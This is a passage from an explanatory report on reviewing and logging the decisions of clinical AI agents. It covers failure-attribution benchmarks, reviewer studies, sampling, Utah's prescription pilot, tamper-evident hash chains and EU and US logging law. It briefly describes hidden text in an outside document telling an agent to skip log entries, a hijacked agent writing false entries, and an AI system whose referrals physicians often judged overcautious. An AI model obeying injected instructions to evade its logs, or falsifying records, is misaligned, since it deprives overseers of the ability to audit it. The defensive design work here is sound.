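The comparison is rough, because the researchers wrote the summaries by hand and tested each one on a different set of three tasks. But the participants' explanations are consistent with the results, since those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart of the dialysis decision of 14 October would also look reasonable. It would show the agent reading the weight, subtracting the target and checking the limit, but not that the weight of 72.8 kg was mistyped.

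For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that linked the checklist to the full trace, and tested it on 12 new people. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new display, a difference that chance could easily produce. More worryingly, the published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions. The gain came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer right answers with the new display.

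With the new display, participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But those who missed one were more confident in their mistaken judgment, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The display put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent's trace described as met, even where the trace was wrong.

A nephrologist knows dialysis far better than these participants knew aquarium prices, and so might have questioned a weight gain of 3.2 kg. Expertise helps less when the summary leaves out the unusual value. Participants particularly liked seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had failed to find. A clinical log could easily show both at the top, for example "No medication list from other hospitals. Assumed no changes."

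### Software that looks for the faulty step

Failure attribution means identifying which step, and which agent or person, caused a bad result. Researchers who automate it mostly test their software on *Who&When*, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

The headline results on this benchmark in 2025 were 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred. Step scores varied with the kind of case. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, cite original step scores of 25.5% and 8.8% for the benchmark's two parts.

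In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) improved on this by giving the language model less to read. Their software, DuoTrace, learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. It scores each step of a failed run by how unusual it is and keeps the top 20%, plus the steps directly connected to them. A language model then searches these steps for the fault.

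In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of recording more information in logs. The *Who&When* benchmark records what each agent produced but not what it received, and they estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from those outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, records the full inputs, settings and tool results for 220 failures.

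| Benchmark and method | Responsible agent | Decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| *Who&When*, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *Who&When*, 2026, an existing method called CORRECT | 62.5% | 41.9% |
| *Who&When*, 2026, CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full trace | 66% | 30% |
| TraceElephant, full trace and the chance to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

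Scores on the two benchmarks are not comparable because the failures differ. Chen and colleagues report gains from the full trace of 22% for the agent and 76% for the step. These gains are relative, equal to about 12 and 13 percentage points.

Leaving out only the inputs lowered the step score from 30% to 19%, which is good evidence that the log should contain a copy of everything the agent received.

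Zhang and colleagues got better results by removing normal-looking steps from what the model was shown, while Chen and colleagues did so by adding the context needed to understand a step. A hospital can do both by storing everything and having software choose what a reviewer sees first. Long logs are still a problem. On the 58 longer runs in *Who&When*, the best combination found the decisive step 31.0% of the time, compared with 58.7% on the 126 shorter ones.

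The TraceElephant scores in the table are for software that was given the right answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy on full traces fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. After a clinical accident, people may still disagree about what the right dose was. The failures also come from web research and programming rather than clinical care, and many of the models tested are well behind those in use in December 2026, so newer ones may do better. At the published rates, a hospital should treat the software's answer as a suggestion of where to start reading the log.

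People and software may find errors best when they work together. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave scientists an "audit agent" that could answer questions about an AI system's recorded research, trace a claim to its evidence and rerun an analysis. Scientists who used it identified 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the work by hand. In one experiment the researchers had planted the errors, and the comparison group had only the paper and the code, so part of the advantage comes from the fuller record. Nobody appears to have tested this approach on clinical logs.

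### When no single step is to blame

Attribution scores assume that each failure has one decisive step and people can agree on it. Before they discussed the cases, the experts who labelled TraceElephant agreed fairly well on the step, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But their answers depended on a convention of blaming a later step if it was meant to catch the mistake and missed it.

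By that rule, the decisive step on 14 October was the nurse's approval at 07:06. Under the counterfactual test based on the earliest correctable error, it would be the typing mistake at 06:54. The answer depends on the definition used, and neither definition identifies the screen that hid the patient's usual weight gain.

Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed runs of a customer-service agent and used replay to look for the action after which success became impossible. They found such an action in only 66 runs (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped while the task could still be completed. The share of failures with a decisive step varies with the task, from about 2% in simulated retail to 87% in a telecom benchmark with a different agent.

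When an agent gives up, annotators by convention label the step where it gave up, which is usually near the end. Always choosing the last step, without reading the log, therefore matched the label in 67% to 96% of cases on some sets of failures. On failures where replay confirmed a decisive step, this method did little better than chance.

This objection does not invalidate every result. On the shorter *Who&When* runs, always naming the first step scores 15.9%, while the best published method that Naagarajan and Streif cite scores 51.6%. They recommend reporting the margin by which a method beats the best such rule. A hospital offered attribution software should ask the vendor for that margin.

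If an agent never requests an overdue tacrolimus level, the log has no entry for that error, so software that has to select an entry as the error will select the wrong one. A reviewer looking for such omissions would do better to start from the tests and other actions that were due.

### Rating every decision in a case

Another approach is to judge every decision separately rather than look for a single source of failure. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who are not the TraceElephant team, did this in November with 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from an American database and 108 published case descriptions from several specialties. They had AI systems make new decisions on these past cases and did not study logs from agents in use.

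The researchers divided each admission into checkpoints, usually one for each day with new results. At each checkpoint, the AI system received only what clinicians could have known by then, along with its own earlier decisions. If the timing of a fact was uncertain, the researchers released it on the latest plausible day, so that an error in the reconstructed timeline would delay information rather than reveal it too early. They also withheld the clinicians' opinions and plans.

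Each decision then received one rating for clinical validity, from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (acceptable), and another for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). A single error count would mix validity with harm, even though an unnecessary blood test may be unacceptable practice and do almost no harm, and a defensible treatment can still be risky.

Three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated each decision in a sample of 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements. The annotators knew the patient's final diagnosis but not what happened after the checkpoint. A language model rated all the runs under written rules against hindsight, which required it to accept any defensible alternative and not to penalise a missed diagnosis before the evidence supported it.

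Among the hospital runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm (95% interval 42.9% to 66.9%), and 24.8% included at least one clinically unacceptable decision. The potential harm figure was 76.2% for the American admissions and 39.6% for the published cases. Stronger systems did better but still often made potentially unsafe decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its hospital runs, and 35.2% of those included a potentially unsafe decision.

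No patient was exposed to these decisions, so harm here means what clinicians thought could have followed. When all ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether a decision was potentially unsafe was only 0.16, where 0 is again chance. The language model rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians. A hospital that relied on software for these ratings might count twice as many dangerous decisions as its own physicians would, and one that relied on a single physician would get ratings that depended on which physician it chose.

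The most common type of failure was leaving out an urgent action, which is also the type that single-step attribution handles worst. Checkpoints make such omissions easier to see because the reviewer asks at each one what the patient needed at that point. Dialysis sessions would work well as checkpoints.

### What happens after a correction

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a correction gets an AI system to act safely again. They stopped each run at its first serious error and continued it from that point in four ways: with no feedback, with only an instruction to reconsider, with a structured correction, and with the same correction in ordinary prose. The corrections stated the problem, the right action and the reason. Clinicians rated 150 such errors without knowing which version they were reading.

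| Outcome | "Rejected, reconsider" | Structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error gone at the next checkpoint | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error gone and the next decision defensible and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated unsafe problem within two checkpoints | 19.7% | 30.2% |

Prose worked about as well as the structured version, at 72.6%, so the content of the correction mattered and the format hardly did.

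The rise in new problems is less certain than the benefit, since its interval runs from 1.9 to 19.1 percentage points. Few of the corrections were themselves risky. The researchers suspect that the systems kept following corrections after new results had made them out of date. Suppose a nurse tells a dialysis agent on Monday to remove less fluid because the patient has diarrhoea. By Friday the diarrhoea has stopped and the patient's ankles are swollen, but the agent still proposes removing less fluid and cites Monday's instruction.

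An override without a stated reason may therefore stop one bad action without improving the agent's next proposal. This strengthens the case for asking clinicians to explain large changes, despite the extra work. A reviewer should also read the two or three decisions that follow an override. The log should record the date and circumstances of each correction so that the agent, or a later reader, can tell when the correction no longer applies.

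### How many decisions to review

Most decisions never lead to an event or an override, so a hospital also has to sample. If a fraction $p$ of decisions is wrong and a reviewer checks $n$ at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose 1 decision in 200 is wrong, so $p = 0.005$. For 100 decisions, the chance is $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or about 39%.

| Decisions reviewed | Chance of including at least one error |
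|---|---|
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 300 | 78% |
| 598 | 95% |
| 919 | 99% |

Even if a reviewer checks 100 decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. Participants in the third user study missed nearly half the errors. A reviewer who notices only half needs to check 1,197 decisions instead of 598 for a 95% chance of finding one error. Improving the display or giving reviewers more time may therefore help as much as doubling the sample.

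An ordinary sample contains too few errors to measure how often reviewers notice them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 100 randomly chosen items with two defects, where missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Planting errors in the sample avoids this problem, as long as nobody mistakes the rate of planted errors for the real error rate.

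Errors also come in clusters. Imagine a clinic with 200 patients who each have 13 sessions a month, where a faulty memory note spoils every proposal for one patient. One proposal in 200 is wrong, as before. If a reviewer picks 598 sessions at random across the clinic, the sample will very probably include a bad one. Reading all 13 sessions of 46 randomly chosen patients also covers 598 sessions, but has only a 23% chance of including the affected patient. Reading a few sessions from every patient is therefore a better way to find faults tied to one patient.

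### Directing review towards risk

A reviewer can find more errors by starting with decisions that look risky, such as large dose changes, proposals based on old results, or any decision made in the first week after a software update. The gain depends on how well these criteria separate wrong decisions from right ones.

Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor that flags agent runs whose internal activity differs from that of successful runs. With the monitor set to flag 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alerts were real failures if 5% of all runs failed, and 6% were if 1% failed. These figures imply that it caught about 63% of failures.

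If the trigger performed the same on 20,000 clinical decisions, of which 100 were wrong, it would flag 63 of the wrong ones and 1,990 of the right ones.

| Reviewing 100 decisions | Errors expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random from all 20,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Chosen at random from the 2,053 flagged | 3.1 | 96% |

For the same effort, the triggered review finds about six times as many errors. But 37 wrong decisions never raise a flag. These may be the most instructive errors, since nobody thought to write a trigger for them. The hospital also cannot estimate its overall error rate from the flagged decisions alone.

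A hospital therefore needs some random review as well, and should keep its results separate from those of triggered review. If random review finds an error that no trigger caught, someone should work out what would have caught it. Using the agent's requests for help as the only trigger would be unwise, because the agent does not request help when it is confident in a wrong answer.

### Physician review in Utah's prescription pilot

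A pilot in Utah provides a public example of a review schedule that loosens over time. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests for about 190 common drugs. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The pilot is not about kidney care, but an AI agent in transplant care might do similar work when renewing long-term drugs.

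The Utah Department of Commerce set out the rules in April in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). In Phase One, a physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In Phase Two, physicians review renewals soon after the system issues them. In Phase Three, they check a random sample. The system must pass complex cases to a physician in every phase. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked the state to suspend the pilot, but it refused because physicians were still approving every renewal.

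Published accounts conflict on how many cases are reviewed in Utah's pilot. Healthesystems' *Utah Launches AI Prescription Renewal Pilot Program for Chronic Conditions* (2026) summarises the contract as 250 patients in Phase One, full review of the next 1,000 in Phase Two, and 5–10% a month after that. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figures for the first two phases. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, which would make the total much larger. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Phase Two will sample 10% of cases.

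If 1 renewal in 200 is wrong and each of the 1,000 patients has one renewal, a full review would have a 99% chance of including at least one error, compared with 39% for a 10% sample. In Phase Three, a 5–10% sample would leave at least 90% of wrong renewals unread, though over several months it could still reveal a common fault.

The pilot was still in Phase One after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed these cases, and at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of all the recommended renewals.

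The 97% agreement rate is generous. As described, the second physician saw only the disagreements, so a second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. A fairer check would also send some of the agreed renewals to a second physician. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

A more basic limit is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician would see nothing wrong with the case. To catch the omission, a reviewer would have to contact some patients or compare the case with their full medical records.

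The state collects more than agreement rates. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports with redacted excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, and reports of any harm the company learns about. About three months in, the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

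The system passed the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. Tuning may well help patients, but physicians would have reviewed only the earlier version. A transplant centre that adopted a similar schedule for tacrolimus renewals should restart the count of reviewed cases after any change that lets the agent approve more.

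## Keeping the log complete, unaltered, private and lawful

A reviewer can find an error only if the log contains it and nobody has changed the entry since. A log is complete if it has an entry for every event the hospital meant to record. It has integrity if every entry is unchanged since the software wrote it, and confidentiality if only people who need an entry can read it.

These aims conflict. A complete log of the dialysis session of 14 October contains the patient's weights, treatment and notes, so a thief who copied it would get part of the medical record. If the hospital stored only hashes of those data, neither a thief nor an investigator would learn much from them. Erasing a patient's data on request leaves a gap that can look like tampering. Restricting who can read the log also leaves fewer people able to notice that something is missing.

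### A logger separate from the agent

If an agent writes its own log, a fault in the agent can also corrupt the log. An agent that wrongly concludes it has paged a nurse will record the page as sent. A document from outside the hospital could contain hidden text instructing the agent to skip log entries.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format for AI agents, therefore recommends an independent recorder for the top three of five trust levels. The recorder can be a separate program running beside the agent or a gateway, which is software that passes the agent's requests to other systems. The recorder should sign each entry with a secret key that the agent does not have.

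Noori and colleagues also suggest placing MedLog at such gateways, partly because a hospital can then log a vendor's existing system without waiting for the vendor to change it. The software sends its entries to a write-only address. A hijacked agent could still send false entries, but it could not alter old ones or read other patients' entries.

A gateway does not record what happens inside the agent. If the agent rewrites a memory note, the gateway records nothing until the note appears in a later request. The agent therefore has to report some events itself. Each entry should name the component that wrote it, so that a reviewer can treat entries written by the agent with more caution. The people who run the agent should not have permission to delete entries.

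The hospital also has to decide what the agent may do when the logger fails. Noori and colleagues do not want logging to delay a model's answer or an alert. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires an entry before any action that changes another system. The two rules conflict during an outage, and the sensible choice depends on the action. A page about a blood pressure of 92/52 should go out at once, while a new target weight can wait. The device can store the entry about the page and send it later, as Noori and colleagues propose for clinics with unreliable connections. Until then, the entry exists only on that device, where a fault or a person could delete it.

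### A hash chain on three entries

A hash chain makes later changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before. The software calculates a code for every entry from its content and the previous code:

$$c_n = H(e_n, c_{n-1})$$

Here $e_n$ is the entry, $c_n$ is its code and $H$ is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose codes are usually written as 64 characters. A much simpler rule can show the principle. It multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting code is 0.

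| Entry | Number used | Calculation | Stored code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent receives an arrival weight of 72.8 kg | 728 | 7 × 0 + 728 = 728 | 728 |
| Agent proposes removing 3.3 l | 33 | 7 × 728 + 33 = 5,129 | 129 |
| Nurse N-31 approves | 31 | 7 × 129 + 31 = 934 | 934 |

Suppose someone later changes 72.8 to 71.8 in the first entry to hide the typing error. An auditor who recalculates the first code gets 718, but the log has 728. If the forger also replaces 728 with 718, the second code should be 059, but the log has 129. To hide the change, the forger would have to replace every code from the edited entry onwards.

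Anyone with full control of the log can do that. The new codes, 718, 059 and 444, would be consistent with each other. The auditor could detect the forgery only by comparing 444 with a copy of the original last code, 934, kept where the forger could not change it.

The same copy reveals whether entries have been deleted from the end of the log. If someone deletes the nurse's approval, the two remaining entries still have valid codes, 728 and 129, and the log looks as if nobody approved anything in that session. The auditor can tell that an entry is missing only because the copy shows that the latest code should be 934.

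A forger could easily find a different entry that gives the same code under the toy rule, but there is no known practical way to do this with SHA-256. The SHA-256 calculation covers the whole entry, including its time.

Sharif recommends storing a closing code for each session in a separate system that accepts only additions. A dialysis clinic could send its codes to the transplant centre or to a commercial time-stamping service. If the clinic sends them only at midnight, someone could rewrite the morning's entries at noon without detection. Sharif's format stores each entry's code in the next entry, so the newest entry is also unprotected until another follows, unless the recorder has signed it.

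A broken chain shows that someone changed the log, but it cannot restore the original, so the hospital also needs a backup. The chain also does not reveal harmful actions that the log recorded correctly, such as a surgeon narrowing a patient's donor criteria through an authorised account.

### Events that never reached the log

If the agent read a memory note on 14 October but the software never logged the read, the three codes would be the same and the chain would pass every check. Finding a missing entry requires a count from another system.

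Suppose a clinic's dialysis machines recorded 2,600 sessions last month, but the log contains only 2,574 pre-session checks. Either the agent did not run before 26 sessions or the logger missed them, and the clinic should find out which. It can also compare the log with the orders placed under the agent's account and with the vendor's bill for model calls.

Sharif's format helps with sessions that start properly and then fail. After a crash, the agent has to write an entry documenting the gap, and monitoring software should look for sessions that have no closing entry. Neither measure finds a session that never appeared in the log.

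For some uses of AI, the hospital has no independent count to check the log against. For example, a nephrologist who asks a chatbot on a personal phone whether an antifungal interacts with tacrolimus leaves no trace in the hospital's systems. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that MedLog would miss such use.

They also warn that people may start to manipulate the numbers. If a hospital judges an AI team by its recorded adverse events, the team can improve its score by logging fewer kinds of event. The hospital should therefore decide in advance what the log must contain, and record every change to the logging settings as a separate event.

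### The European AI Act

The AI Act's main logging duties are in three articles. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after it goes on sale and while it is in use. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric identification systems, so it has no such list for a dialysis agent.

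Article 12 mentions events but not reasoning or tamper evidence. Regulation may be moving beyond that wording. In a report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe regulators as converging on tamper-evident trails from which others can reconstruct a system's chain of decisions.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months. Article 26, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, places a matching duty on deployers, such as hospitals. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. A transplant agent's mistakes may take years to show, so the appropriate period for its logs is arguably much longer than six months.

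Because deployers must keep only the logs "under their control", a hospital whose vendor stores all the logs on its own servers may not be obliged to keep any. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains that providers must tell deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and must give the logs to the authorities on request. A hospital that wants its own copy should require one in the contract.

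These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I of the Act. *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, gives that date for most AI-enabled medical devices. The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients.

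The 2028 date applies only to AI that needs outside certification and is a medical device or a safety component of one. That probably includes an agent that proposes tacrolimus doses, but not one that only drafts letters.

Older systems can also be exempt. If a vendor sold the first unit of a model before the deadline, the rules apply to that model only after its design changes significantly. Vendors update AI agents often, so many agents would presumably lose this exemption in time, but each update could start a dispute over whether the change was significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which may matter for public hospitals.

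The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit certain duties where medical device law already gives equal protection. The Commission has to specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The duties it can limit include those in Articles 12 and 19, but not those in Article 26. A hospital could therefore still have to keep logs even if the Commission had limited the vendor's duty to provide them.

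The requirements may change again. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that certify medical devices, says the 2026 amendment kept devices in the part of Annex I where the Act's requirements apply directly. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate proposal to move them to the other part, where the high-risk requirements would apply only if the Commission added them. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for devices that use AI, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants the Commission to propose tailored rules instead, but its position is not yet law.

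### Federal rules in the United States

American federal law has no general requirement to log the decisions of clinical AI. Several older rules cover parts of the task.

The audit controls provision of the security rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law, requires hospitals, clinics and contractors that handle patient data for them to have mechanisms to record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic patient data (45 CFR 164.312(b)). An agent that reads charts works in such a system. The provision does not list what each entry must contain, so an ordinary access log could satisfy it without recording what the agent concluded.

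HIPAA's six-year retention rule, at 45 CFR 164.316(b)(2), covers written policies and procedures, and records of actions, activities or assessments that the security rule requires an organisation to document. That includes a hospital's written report of its regular log review, but does not clearly include the raw log. The rule is often read as covering audit logs anyway, and many hospitals keep theirs for six years to be safe.

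Certified health record software has stricter requirements. Under the federal certification criterion at 45 CFR 170.315(d)(2), the software must record actions involving patient data, must not be able to change or delete those records, and must be able to detect alterations. This is close to the protection a decision log needs, but the criterion applies to the health record's own access log and may not cover an agent running outside the certified software. A separate criterion on decision support requires general information about predictive models, similar to a model card. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing many certification criteria, so a hospital should check which ones still apply before relying on them in a contract.

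The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical agents as medical devices. Software can fall outside its rules if it only supports clinicians and lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation. Device manufacturers must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, while hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. These duties arise only after an event such as a complaint or injury, and no general FDA rule requires an agent to store its reasoning for every decision.

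Dialysis facilities that treat Medicare patients also have to keep patient records for six years after a patient's discharge, transfer or death. This rule covers the agent's explanation if it is part of the chart, but an explanation stored only in a vendor's trace could be lost much sooner.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it reach the agent's reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatically recorded events, kept for at least six months | Not expressly |
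| HIPAA audit controls | Activity in systems with electronic patient data | No |
| HIPAA six-year retention | Policies and required written records | No |
| Certified health record software | Actions involving patient data, with protection against changes | No |
| FDA incident reporting | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Only if an investigation needs it |
| Medicare rules for dialysis facilities | Patient records | Only if it is in the patient's record |

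A hospital could comply with every rule in the table and still be unable to establish which weight its agent used on 14 October.

### Logging standards still in draft

The EU cited delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for postponing its deadlines. The most relevant international project is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. It was still a draft in 2025, so anyone citing it in a contract should check whether a final edition has appeared. A European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

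Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is at an earlier stage: it is an Internet-Draft hosted by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and the IETF asks readers to cite it only as work in progress. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027.

The draft is more reliable on engineering than on law. It gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duty for high-risk systems, although the postponement had taken effect three weeks earlier. It also wrongly lists following recognised standards as a requirement of Article 12 and describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard for the whole life cycle of AI systems. A hospital could reasonably adopt the draft's hash chain and independent recorder, but should not use its list of legal requirements to check compliance.

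To protect privacy, Sharif forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the trail and keeps only a hash of the agent's reasoning. Investigators need the originals, so a clinical deployment must add a separate, protected system to store them.

### Patient data in prompts and traces

Most of the patient data in a decision log come from the text the agent sends to its model. That text may also include information about other people. A transplant recipient's file can mention a living donor's test results or a relative's illness, and the donor or relative may not know that an AI agent has read about them.

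European data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, which is called data minimisation. HIPAA has a similar "minimum necessary" rule for many uses, though not for treatment itself. Organisations can best apply this principle by limiting what the agent retrieves. If an agent retrieves a patient's entire chart to check one weight, a complete log has to contain the entire chart, but if it retrieves only the weights and recent sessions, the log can be smaller and still complete. Removing data from the log afterwards would misrepresent what the agent had received.

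Noori and colleagues want MedLog to have the same protection as the health record, including access by role and patient codes in place of names. They also want encryption, which is not provided by default in syslog, the model for their protocol. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that agent logs can become targets for attackers because they contain users' inputs and details of calls to other software. The hospital should therefore secure the log separately from the agent and record who reads it.

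Hashing alone protects short values poorly because they are easy to guess. If a log contained the hash of a body weight alone, a computer could hash all 1,701 weights from 30.0 to 200.0 kg in a fraction of a second and find the match. Combining the weight with a long, secret random number before hashing prevents this.

Patients in Europe can ask an organisation to erase their data, but there are exceptions, such as when the law requires the organisation to keep the data or a legal claim depends on them. When the hospital has to erase an entry, the chain breaks because the next hash depended on the erased content. Sharif's solution is a "tombstone" entry that keeps the original identifier, time and hash but not the content. Checking software then accepts the break.

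Someone could use this to hide a mistake, by erasing the entry and citing a privacy request. A second person should therefore have to authorise each tombstone, and the hospital should keep proof of the request. Alternatively, the hospital can avoid breaking the chain by encrypting each patient's entries with a separate key, calculating the chain from the encrypted text, and destroying the key when it has to erase the data. The codes remain valid, but nobody can read the entries. However, if the hospital loses a key by accident, that patient's whole log becomes unreadable.

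Vendors have reasons to resist detailed logs. Noori and colleagues warn that someone with enough recorded inputs and outputs could imitate the model, reconstruct the vendor's instructions to it, or work out whether particular data were used to train it. They propose technical safeguards and contracts that forbid reverse engineering. The contracts should still let investigators read the vendor's instructions, because those may have caused the error under investigation.

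### Monitoring of staff

A log that shows whether a nurse really reviewed a proposal also shows how fast the nurse works, how often the nurse disagrees with the agent and perhaps when the nurse takes a break. Managers could use it to rank staff. Nurses who knew this might leave every proposal open for a minute while doing something else, which would look like a real review in the log.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, employers that use a high-risk system in the workplace must tell affected workers and their representatives. Noori and colleagues go further and want clinicians strongly represented on the body that governs the log. They also advise hospitals to present the log as a tool for learning.

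Staff will believe this only if the rules support it. A hospital could replace names with codes such as N-31 in routine statistics and let investigators look up the name only after an event. Sharif recommends identifying people by a pseudonym or a role. A role alone would often not be enough, because a reviewer may need to ask a particular nurse why a message went unopened.

### Lawsuits and patients' access

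In American malpractice cases, courts have ordered hospitals to hand over access logs, and a patient's lawyer would probably request an agent's decision log as well. Federal law protects some analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, but it generally doesn't protect records that exist for other purposes. A hospital might therefore be able to keep a committee's discussion of an accident confidential but still have to disclose the log entries the committee discussed.

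A hospital that records less for this reason also takes a risk, because a sparse log may lack evidence that would defend its staff. In the October case, the complete log would show that the nurse did not approve an impossible subtraction, but the memory note about the patient's usual weight gain would help the patient's lawyer against the hospital or the vendor. Once a hospital reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to stop routine deletion of relevant records, so it needs a way to exempt one patient's entries from the normal deletion schedule.

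Noori and colleagues suggest keeping the AI's clinical outputs in the health record and only pointers to them in MedLog. They expect this to keep the log out of the legal medical record and out of the "designated record set", the records that HIPAA gives patients a right to see. This may not always work, because the designated record set includes records that a provider uses to make decisions about a patient, and an agent that reads its own memory notes before each session uses them that way. Excluding the log from the set also would not prevent a court from obtaining it.

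Noori and colleagues also imagine patients downloading AI interaction records with their other health data to check what information the AI had. A dialysis patient who is weighed three times a week might well be the first to notice that 72.8 kg was wrong.

### Storage, and a transplant that fails years later

Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog would produce gigabytes to terabytes of data a day in a hospital. At one terabyte a day, ten years of logs would come to 3,650 terabytes, before backups. They propose three ways to reduce storage: storing pointers to large data instead of copies, recording full traces for only a sample of decisions, and keeping summaries longer than details. Compression also helps, since an agent may send the same chart text to its model a dozen times and only one copy has to be stored.

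A hypothetical case shows the risk of these savings. Every month for a year, an agent reviews a kidney recipient's tacrolimus level and proposes leaving the dose unchanged, although the level is always slightly below the target range. Four years later, a biopsy shows chronic rejection. An investigator wants to know whether the agent had the right target range and whether its input ever included the earlier levels.

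| Method | What the hospital keeps | What the investigator may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers | The database address of each input | The inputs, if someone has corrected, moved or deleted them |
| Random sampling of 10% | Full traces of about one decision in ten | The traces of about 11 of the 12 reviews |
| Sampling triggered by risk | Full traces of decisions that looked unusual | All 12, because "no change" looked routine each time |
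| Tiered retention | Brief summaries for years, details for a few months | The prompt, the inputs and the exact wording, so nobody can replay the decision |

Pointers can break accidentally. The hospital in Bern, whose MedLog records consist largely of pointers, moved to a new data management system in 2024, before the pilot, and its team had to remap the model's inputs. A pointer from 2023 would have needed remapping too, and few hospitals would think to update old log entries during such a move.

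If full traces are kept for a random 10% of reviews, there is a 72% chance ($1 - 0.9^{12}$) that at least one of the 12 reviews has one. One trace might reveal a wrong target range, but it would not show how the agent responded as the low levels continued. Keeping every trace for 10% of patients would give complete histories, which are better for studying slow harm, but the other 90% of patients would have no traces.

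Noori and colleagues recognise that risk-triggered sampling favours cases someone already considers unusual and may miss failures that develop slowly. Tiered retention has a related weakness, because whoever designs the summary has to guess what will matter years later. A summary such as "level reviewed, dose unchanged, pharmacist approved" would leave out the target range the agent used, which the investigator needs.

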